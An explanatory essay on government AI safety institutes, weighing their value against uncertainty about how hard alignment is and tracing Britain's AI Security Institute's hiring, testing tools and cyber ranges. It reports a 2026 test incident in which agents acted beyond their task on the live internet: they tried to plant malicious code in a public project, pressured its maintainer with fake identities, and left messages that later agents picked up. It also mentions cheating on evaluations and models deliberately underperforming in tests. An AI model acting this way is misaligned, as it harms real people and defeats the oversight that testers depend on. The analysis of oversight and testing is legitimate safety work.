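# Government AI safety institutes as an investment under uncertainty about how hard alignment is

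## What it means to invest without knowing how hard alignment is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without the power to regulate anyone. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and several other governments have since set up similar bodies. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make AI systems do what people intend once they are much more capable than today's. One argument for funding these institutes is that a government with its own experts, tools and access to the systems will do better whether the problem proves easy, moderately hard or close to hopeless, so ministers can spend the money before researchers know which it is.

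Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. The problem arises because developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that people or other models rate highly, rather than writing the systems' behaviour line by line. A system can earn high ratings because it has learned the intended aim, or because it has learned a different aim that produces the same outputs during training. Alignment difficulty is the amount of work, if any amount suffices, needed to make systems far more capable than today's pursue the intended aim. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) opens its survey of the question by acknowledging that the field has no consensus on the answer.

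### Three worlds

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, describes three kinds of scenario for how hard alignment might be. In the optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely enough. The main ones are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the better-rated ones, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating itself using a written set of principles. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. We can call these the easy, intermediate and hard worlds.

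Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) uses a finer scale, ranking possible worlds by the least demanding technique that would be enough to align AI. The 2024 follow-up groups the ten levels into bands that roughly match Anthropic's three.

| World | Levels | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–3 | Ordinary training, human feedback, or AI feedback from written principles |
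| Intermediate | 4–7 | AI-assisted oversight, tools that inspect a model's internal processes, contained experiments on dangerous systems |
| Hard | 8–10 | Theory worked out in advance, a replacement for deep learning, or nothing at all |

Two thresholds on this scale matter for any government that hopes to learn by testing. Martin assumes that above level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a capable system with perfect human ratings has probably learned to produce whatever its raters approve of. Above level 7, capabilities jump so suddenly that researchers can no longer learn much about stronger systems from experiments on weaker ones. The ordering is Martin's estimate, and he invites corrections. The top band is wider than Anthropic's pessimistic scenario because it includes levels 8 and 9, where solutions exist but nobody has them. That difference may matter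 little to a government planning a few years ahead, so the hard world is best defined to include every case in which a method may not arrive in time.

The most urgent work depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, misuse makes up a larger share of the remaining danger because, Martin argues, an aligned system is equally open to misuse however hard it was to align. If the difficulty is intermediate, research and the time to apply it are scarce. If alignment is very hard, Anthropic writes that its own role would be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot work and to sound the alarm. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on the essay, found this unpersuasive because Anthropic doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, including its own, when everyone involved would face strong pressure to accelerate. This is a fair reason to want someone without a product to sell to gather the same evidence.

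These differences make it hard to find a strategy that suits all three worlds. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* argues that strategies necessary for success in an easy world could cause an existential catastrophe in a hard one. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares cooperative development, a national race for advantage and a global moratorium, and concludes that the preferred strategy depends on how hard alignment is and how much time is left. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* says that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but any actual one will probably work only in some.

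The case for the institutes is that they inform strategy, whether a government wants to speed up AI development or stop it. *AI preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, applies the same reasoning when it tests policy options against five futures and keeps the twenty that perform well in all of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which imagines the US government taking over the development of human-level AI, also applies it, recommending that such a project keep reassessing how hard alignment is and stay free to change course. Expertise would help with this, because a government can only change course in time if somebody notices the reason to.

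### What "difficulty-agnostic" could mean

An investment that is supposed to help in whichever world is the real one is called difficulty-agnostic. The phrase can stand for several claims, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let $p_E$, $p_I$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of the easy, intermediate and hard worlds, which add up to one. Let $v_E$, $v_I$ and $v_H$ be the good that an institute does in each, compared with what would have happened without it, and let $c$ be its cost in the same units. Then the expected value of building it is

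$$EV = p_E v_E + p_I v_I + p_H v_H - c$$

or in words, the sum over worlds of probability times value in that world, minus the cost. Someone who calls the institute difficulty-agnostic could mean any of these:

- It has positive value everywhere: $v_E$, $v_I$ and $v_H$ are all above zero.
- It has similar value everywhere: $v_E$, $v_I$ and $v_H$ are roughly equal.
- It is the best use of the money everywhere: in no world would the same sum do more good if the government spent it on something else.

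The easiest claim to believe is that an institute has positive value however hard alignment turns out to be. It is also the least useful to a government, because that value could still vary enormously with the difficulty. An institute could stop a few computer crimes if alignment is easy and help to prevent a catastrophe if alignment is moderately hard. To know what the institute is worth, a finance ministry would still need some estimate of how likely each level of difficulty is, which the word "agnostic" seemed to make unnecessary.

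An institute can have positive value at every level of alignment difficulty and still be a worse investment than the alternatives. If alignment is easy, hardening hospitals and power grids against attack might be worth more than an institute, while theoretical research might be worth almost nothing. At difficulty level 8, theoretical research might be worth far more than an institute.

Positive value everywhere does not even guarantee that the investment is worth making, because $c$ is still to be subtracted. The version that would do the job is a bit stronger: the value exceeds the cost in each world. If that holds, $EV$ is positive whatever the probabilities are, and people who disagree completely about alignment can vote for the same budget. (They may still disagree about its size.)

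Defenders of the institutes could reasonably settle for a weaker claim. An investment can be second best at every level of alignment difficulty and still have the highest expected value, if each alternative does badly at some level. Hedges are usually like this. But the hedge's advantage depends on how likely each level is, and someone confident about how hard alignment is should instead choose the option that works best at that difficulty.

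An institute's value depends on what would have happened without it. If a company would have found and fixed a flaw anyway, an institute that finds the same flaw has added very little, however good its report.

### How one negative term reverses the sign

Suppose the institute helps in the easy and intermediate worlds and does harm in the hard one. Write $g$ for its average benefit across the two worlds where it helps, weighted by their relative likelihood, and $L$ for the size of the harm. The formula becomes

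$$EV = (1 - p_H)\,g - p_H L - c$$

and this is negative whenever

$$p_H > \frac{g - c}{g + L}.$$

As $L$ grows, the fraction on the right shrinks towards zero. So even someone who thinks the hard world is unlikely has to account for it, because a small probability of a large enough harm outweighs likely but modest benefits. The same arithmetic can favour the institutes, because a large positive $v_H$ could justify the whole budget even if the hard world is improbable. The sign of $v_H$ therefore matters, and there are real reasons to worry that it is negative.

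One risk is false reassurance. Suppose an institute tests a model and reports that it found nothing alarming, so ministers relax and the developer releases the model more confidently. If alignment is easy, the reassurance is correct, but if alignment is hard, it is wrong and has removed some caution that would otherwise have remained. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* warns that at high difficulty, even realistic simulations of deployment combined with inspection of a model's internals may give false security, and that institutions may then release unsafe systems too early. Anthropic adds that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Clean test results would therefore be weakest as evidence when alignment is hard, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

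Research funding can go wrong in a different way, because many alignment methods also make systems more useful and easier to sell. Martin argues that when such a method is not enough to solve the problem, work on it at best diverts effort and at worst advances capabilities while concealing misaligned behaviour. He does not conclude that the work should stop, since nobody knows where alignment falls on the difficulty scale, and the same method may be enough if the problem is easier. This uncertainty is a good reason not to be sure that the research does harm, but it does not rule harm out.

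Timing also matters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what would leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster with a few of them can run the finished model. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, other states may have no way to verify that its owner has deleted every copy. An institute that discovers the danger by testing a finished model may therefore discover it too late. Late discovery alone would push $v_H$ towards zero but not below it. $v_H$ turns negative if governments put off tracking chips and training runs because they believe testing is enough.

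### What a technical body can do

The general case for state capacity, meaning a government's ability to understand AI systems without relying on their makers' word, predates the institutes. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about the technology they were regulating, and that the ad hoc expert panels they convened were too slow to supply it. Jess Whittlestone then worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark at Anthropic, but their argument does not depend on any view about catastrophe. Their examples include biased facial recognition, doctored video and industrial robots. A government that cannot measure such things will regulate them poorly whether alignment is easy or hard, so the paper is a natural foundation for the case for investing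 without knowing which.

A body of this kind can help through five functions, and the 2021 proposal covers most of them.

**Measuring models** comes first because the other functions draw on it. Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so continually. They took their example from work on facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were periodic audits, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously.

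Their main reason for keeping the work inside government is to advise ministers. Staff who work close to policymakers can measure what a pending decision depends on and help other departments that deal with the same technology.

Setting standards means deciding what a safety assessment must contain. According to the paper, companies may end up evaluating their own work if governments don't help set these standards.

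**Funding research** becomes less of a guess when officials can see which fields attract many papers but make little progress, or the reverse.

**Responding to incidents** goes furthest beyond the 2021 text, which covers early warning and a national record of harms. Working out what a system did and how to respond takes similar expertise, but at much shorter notice.

A government can move the same staff and tools from one of these functions to another, and from one danger to the next. Whittlestone and Clark count this flexibility among the benefits of building in-house, and it is probably the best argument that an institute would be worth something however hard alignment turns out to be. Their paper does not establish that, though. Its measurements mostly depend on a system's behaviour under test being a fair guide to its behaviour in use, and above level 3 of Martin's scale it is not. Whittlestone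 and Clark also ask for no more access to companies' systems than an ordinary customer could get. That is enough to check a product for bias but not to inspect its internal processes, as level 6 requires. They list as a benefit that monitoring could help a government "identify and develop strategic AI capabilities", which would be a drawback if alignment is hard.

### What would count against the thesis

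Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, companies would deploy harmful systems that officials had no tools to address, surprises would lead to hurried and badly informed laws, and private money would fund measurement that served commercial interests. If these problems are as bad in countries with strong institutes as in countries without them, the institutes are not working as theorized.

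The authors also said that the idea would most naturally fail if the measurement body never quite connected to the parts of government that make decisions. The sign would be that it publishes good technical reports but no minister, regulator or developer acts differently as a result. All three values in the formula would then be close to zero, leaving only the cost.

Evidence that the institutes do harm would weaken the case for them more than evidence that they are useless. For example, a developer or a minister might cite a clean government test to justify releasing a model that then proved dangerous in a way the test could not have caught. One such case would not prove that $v_H$ is negative, but a pattern of them would make it very hard to defend the claim that the institutes have positive value however hard alignment is.

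An institute could also drift into work that matters in only one world. If it spent nearly all its budget on criminal misuse, it might be an excellent investment for the easy world but a weak one for the others, so it would not be difficulty-agnostic even if every project succeeded. It may also take years to learn whether we are in the intermediate or hard world, so an institute that a new government can abolish or redirect before then is worth less in those worlds than its current work suggests.

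The claim that the institutes are the best use of the money takes the least evidence to refute, because it would be enough to find one alternative that did more good for the same money at one possible level of alignment difficulty.

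## Britain's AI Security Institute: how a government hired a technical team

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the oldest of these bodies and one of the largest. The case for investing in such institutes assumes that a government can hire people who understand frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI companies compete for those people and pay them more than a ministry can, so it was far from obvious in 2023 that Britain could hire them.

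### From taskforce to institute

AISI began under Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large models on which companies build other products. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur. His term began on 12 June 2023, according to the science department's register of *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* reported that the government likened the team to the Vaccine Taskforce, which had helped speed up the delivery of Covid vaccines. One of Hogarth's first jobs was to prepare for an international summit on AI.

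The team soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to AISI's careers page. By early February 2024, AISI had taken on 23 researchers since October and had begun pre-deployment testing, in which developers give it access to models to test before their public release.

### How a ministry hired scarce experts

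British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which takes time, but the best AI researchers expect to be hired much faster. In their field, it normally takes about a week to go from application to starting work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024, AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for a way round the problem.

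Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed AISI, argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. Applying separately for every researcher would still have been slow, so the Commission and AISI tried out "class approvals". The Commission approved a type of role and a way of choosing people for it, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then appoint anyone who met those conditions without further approval.

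The Commission first allowed only a small number of these appointments, then raised the limit as AISI reported back and showed that it was keeping to the conditions. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. The Commission calls the pilot successful, though it is judging its own scheme. It also publishes the names of people appointed through the more senior exceptions, which show that AISI used the scheme.

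The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people appointed to AISI between April and October 2025, including the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer and several software engineers. All 15 had temporary 24-month appointments. The appointees in other parts of government were all on secondment from other employers, so AISI was the only body on the list that hired people directly.

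Pay was the next obstacle, because civil service grades set salaries far below what AI engineers can earn elsewhere. AISI kept the ordinary base salary and added a "technical talent allowance". Its advert for a *Cyber Security Researcher* gives the amounts:

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
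| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |

The allowance makes up about half of the total. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which adds about £16,000 a year at level 5. Another advert, for a Sub Team Lead in research on controlling AI systems, lists pay of up to £145,000.

These salaries are high for the British state, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI pays less than the private sector and still attracts top technical people. Part of the attraction is probably work they couldn't do elsewhere. AISI offers early access to models from several competing companies, plenty of computing power and research "without product pressure". Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, according to *Inside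 the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Some jobs also require security vetting. Counter-terrorism checks and ordinary security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten, so a newly arrived expert may have to wait years before working on the most sensitive material.

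The senior hires came early, which probably made the later ones easier. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Jade Leung had led OpenAI's governance team, and Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal came from Oxford. The government used their names to persuade other researchers to apply. People hired from the companies that AISI tests may go easy on former colleagues or future employers, and Hogarth had to declare his outside interests for a similar reason. But someone who has never worked on a frontier model would struggle to judge one.

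In mid-2026 AISI reported having £66 million a year in funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It has no legal power to demand access to unreleased models, so it depends on the companies' goodwill.

AISI's links to the centre of government came largely through its senior staff. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had run the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office at No 10, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. His successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. From August 2025 Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

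These links matter because Whittlestone and Clark warned that a measurement body might never connect with the officials who make decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) concluded that AISI appeared to have more influence across its government than its American counterpart did, citing its work with the National Cyber Security Centre as well as Leung and Beaumont. But influence that depends on one person holding two jobs can disappear when that person leaves either one.

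### How many people work there, and how long they stay

AISI has grown from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which hired one of AISI's strategists in 2026. DSIT (2026) reported over 100 technical staff in its annual accounts for 2025–26. The New York Times put the total at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with "hundreds" unless the newspaper counted only technical staff. The technical count is more useful here because testing and research depend on those staff. The institute went from 23 new researchers in its first winter to more than 100 technical staff in a little over two years, which is fast growth for a government team.

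Turnover is harder to judge from the outside, though it has clearly been high at the top. In March 2025 AISI's six listed leaders were Ilott, Leung, Irving, Summerfield, Gal and Hogarth. By November 2026 at least four of them had left those posts. Ilott had been promoted to run AI policy at DSIT, Leung had become AISI's vice-chair, and the careers page described Irving as its former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. Among less senior staff, Antony Declercq, once head of institutional strategy, now works on AI policy at the research organisation RAND, according to its page *Antony Declercq*. These cases are too few to estimate a turnover rate, and some of these people moved to jobs where the government could still use their knowledge.

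The short contracts are a bigger worry. A *Cyber Security researcher* advert is for applicants available for at least 24 months. The 15 appointments in the Commission's list also last 24 months, and they end during 2027 unless the government extends them or finds the holders permanent jobs. Two years is enough to build a test and use it on several generations of models, but it may be too short to learn how hard alignment is, so progress on that question depends a good deal on the work departing researchers leave for their successors.

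### Inspect

AISI's best answer to that problem is probably Inspect, the testing software that it developed and published for anyone to use and modify. To test a model, researchers need tasks, a way to run the model on them, and a way to score the results. Inspect provides common code for all three. In a hacking test, for example, the software can set up a computer isolated from the internet, let the model type commands there, record every step, and check whether the model found a hidden file. A researcher can then switch to another company's model without rebuilding the test.

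AISI has added InspectCyber, a related tool for hacking tests, and ControlArena, for experiments on whether people can keep an AI system in check even if it is somewhat misaligned. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, and called them the most widely used government-backed evaluation tools. Beaumont is the institute's director, so he is praising his own organisation, and limiting the comparison to government-backed tools excludes most competitors. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, also found that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

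Shared software can outlast the team that wrote it because its users don't need that team's permission to keep using it. If a British government closed AISI, an institute in another country could still run AISI's tests and repair the code. New recruits may also arrive already knowing the tool, so they spend less of a two-year contract learning it. And when two governments test models with the same software, they can compare results more easily and focus their disagreements on the models rather than the testing method.

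There are limits to how much Inspect can preserve. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard for the whole testing industry, but only with sustained government support. AI models and the tools they use change quickly, so someone has to keep the software up to date. Having the code also doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models, or the judgement to tell a real danger from a badly designed test. Above level 3 on Martin's scale, passing a test is still weak evidence of alignment. ControlArena is more useful there than an ordinary test of skill, because control research assumes that the model may not be trustworthy.

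### From safety to security

In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government, which had succeeded Sunak's in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, and that other DSIT programmes would deal with bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

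The government also gave the institute new work. Thian reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that the institute would form a criminal misuse team to study AI-related crime. Kyle announced partnerships across government, including one with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

Many observers took this as a retreat. Thian described a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting crime and security threats, and TechRadar ran the headline *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. When Beaumont arrived from GCHQ later that year, MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as another step towards defence and away from safety. Kyle's examples were all of people misusing AI, and none involved loss of control, where people can no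 longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. If the institute had dropped that subject, it would have become mainly an investment for a world where alignment is easy.

AISI kept working on alignment and control after it changed its name in February 2025. It appointed its head of alignment that April. In May techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, listed keeping AI under meaningful human control among the risk areas in the institute's new research agenda. During the year AISI also built a benchmark for early signs that models could copy themselves, and worked on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. In mid-2026 it still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, and the *Sub Team Lead* advert shows that it was hiring for control research.

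This supports the other interpretation, that the new label protected the work. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and his remarks about free speech suggest that he wanted to keep it out of political arguments about bias. A minister who cares mainly about economic growth may also find it harder to cut a body concerned with national security than one concerned with safety in general. No public evidence shows whether anyone planned it that way. Beaumont wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's claim that nothing had changed.

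The evidence favours the protective interpretation on loss of control, though a list of research areas does not show how many people work on each. The critics have a better case on bias, because AISI now leaves to others problems such as the biased facial recognition that Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure. That probably matters little if alignment is very hard, but it matters more if alignment is easy, because ordinary failures of AI products would then make up more of the harm.

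### Three prime ministers and three directors

The founding team stayed in place when Labour took power in 2024. Ilott remained director until August 2025, when he became interim director general for AI at DSIT, where he was still responsible for the institute. Beaumont took over as director in September. Around the same time, Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as science secretary and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for AISI, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. During the same period of about two months, the institute's chief technology officer also took on a second job at No 10.

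Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Two technology industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had warned him in an open letter that splitting up work such as AISI's risked slowing momentum, according to pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department*. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, according to a government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Burnham also created a separate AI taskforce there to drive the government's overall AI strategy. A Labour peer defended the changes in the House of Lords, arguing that advances in AI needed a "whole-of-government approach from the centre", Computer Weekly reported.

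The move could help the institute by bringing it closer to the prime minister. It could also draw the institute's experts into the Cabinet Office's other new task, spreading AI through the civil service. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise against diverting them because technical staff are already the institute's scarcest asset. Narayan provided some continuity by keeping responsibility for AI, and he now attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*.

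In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes de Zoete as a technology founder and long-standing government adviser who played a key role in setting up the institute. A Labour government therefore appointed someone who had helped create the institute under a Conservative one, which suggests that neither party regards it as the other's project.

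Leung then left her two full-time jobs at the end of September, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the new taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint another prime ministerial adviser on AI in due course. Unless that person also works at AISI, the institute will have lost the direct link to No 10 that Leung's two jobs gave it.

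## Britain's cyber tests: results, an accident and a warning to the Prime Minister

Since May 2024, AISI has published tests of how well AI models can hack into computers. It also tests them on persuasion and biology, but the hacking tests have produced a measurable trend, its most serious known accident and some of the evidence it gave Burnham in November 2026. They are a good case for checking whether the institute's measurements reach decision-makers, which is where Whittlestone and Clark thought such a body would most naturally fail.

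### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which researchers measure how much of an attack a model can carry out by itself. Experts fill the network with machines, services and weaknesses, and AISI arranges these into a chain so that each successful step makes the next one possible. As in a simpler hacking test, the model types commands to reach a goal, such as a protected piece of data. The researchers count the steps it completes before it uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. They repeat the test several times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

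This is harder than a single hacking puzzle, because the model has to keep a plan going over many steps, but easier than attacking a well-defended company. AISI's first ranges started with the attacker already inside the network, and they had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real intruder who sets off alarms may quickly lose access, whereas a model on one of these ranges could repeat the same mistake many times and only use up tokens.

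Other features of the tests lower the scores. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and thinks models would probably do better with more. A hostile state could pay for more tokens and have a person steer the model when it got stuck. So a range score is a poor estimate of the chance that a model could break into a particular company. It is much better for comparing models, because they are all tested on the same network.

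### How quickly the scores rose

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one on The Last Ones more than a third of the time, even if the two versions were equally good at it. The Cooling Tower result is somewhat better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

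Both versions had the same name. AISI notes that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model, so a government's pre-release test of an early version may be out of date by the time customers get the model.

AISI also has a larger set of short, self-contained hacking tasks, which it uses to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where "length" means the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the best models' horizon is now $H_0$ and it doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it will be

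$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D}.$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that $D$ was 8 months, and the government published that figure the next month in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 the estimate, measured since late 2024, had fallen to 4.7 months. The horizon nearly triples in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and grows almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

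These estimates are not precise to a tenth of a month. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The trend is also based on few models, although leaving out any one of those before Mythos Preview only moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The bigger problem is that only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had capped it at a fairly low 2.5 million tokens per task. The tests therefore can't show how much harder a task the model could handle, so AISI can say that the newest models beat the trend but not by how much.

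Outside data lends some support to the general pace. AISI used results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Software engineering and hacking draw on similar skills, so this is a useful check on AISI's choice of tasks, though it would be stronger if the two organisations tested entirely different models.

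### The accident of July 2026

Since the best models were beating its ranges, AISI needed tougher ones. In July 2026 it compared a new range with an existing one, running seven models a total of 122 times. It let the AI agents, which are models that work through a task alone, use the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it can do as a trusted tester. Organisations that test frontier models commonly did both.

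On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who approved changes, who spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

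AISI responded quickly to the alert, stopping all the runs and isolating the machines within about an hour. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. The rate of 9 in 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves.

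AISI blamed its own set-up for part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the task had no legitimate solution. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models trained to behave well didn't need telling. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July, a week before the alert, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

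The set-up doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without prompting for them. A test of hacking skill can't establish that a model is aligned, but this one produced evidence that a model was not reliably aligned. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the agents treated the people they contacted as real or as part of the exercise, though the harm to anyone who installed the malicious code would have been the same either way. AISI's analysis of how the agents treated these people gave mixed results.

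### Can government testing do more harm than good?

An institute can do harm by giving false reassurance, and the accident showed that its tests can also do harm more directly. To learn the most that a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and give it powerful tools. If those agents had succeeded, a government safety body would have caused the attack. This risk adds to the possible harm $L$ in the formula for the institute's value, and it probably adds most if alignment is hard. Clear instructions and better-behaved models should prevent most repeats if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, a test environment where models run without safeguards is one of the likelier places for people to lose control of a system.

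But closing AISI would not remove this risk, since developers run similar tests themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents of their own that summer. Simon Willison, a software developer, began his note on AISI's accident with "It happened again" (Willison 2026, *Incident Report*). The extra risk from government testing is the risk from its additional runs, minus however much AISI's work reduces the risk of everyone's tests.

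AISI's remedies were fairly ordinary. It promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also said that testers should assume a capable model may go beyond its task. These measures are a small burden compared with the harm from a serious attack, so the accident is a much better argument for careful testing than for no testing. It is still worrying that AISI knew most of this beforehand and left the internet open anyway. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person.

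AISI found the problem, investigated it and wrote the public account itself. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, though the two had not yet agreed what the review would cover. Until an outsider has looked at the records, the public has only AISI's word that there were 19 actions and no harm. Governments wanted to escape this position when they stopped relying on AI companies to assess themselves.

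Disclosure made up for some of this. AISI published its account about a week after the alert, along with a 35-page technical report listing possible causes, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI also told the software platform GitHub and the other affected parties what had happened. Other testers used similar settings, so they could check their own tests for the same mistakes. OpenAI published its own account and called for the industry and outside testers to improve standards for test environments. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the summer's incidents a "serious reminder" of AI's risks and asked for strong safeguards and real-time oversight.

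On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI was now deliberately testing for behaviour it had first encountered by accident. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did on 23 October. The incident therefore led to useful research, which would have been of little help to other testers without disclosure.

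Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That is less plausible for AISI than for a company, since AISI has no model to sell. It does have a budget to defend and depends on political attention, so it could benefit from a frightening story. But this story was also about AISI's own mistakes, which makes it an unlikely choice for publicity.

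### A range that was supposed to last

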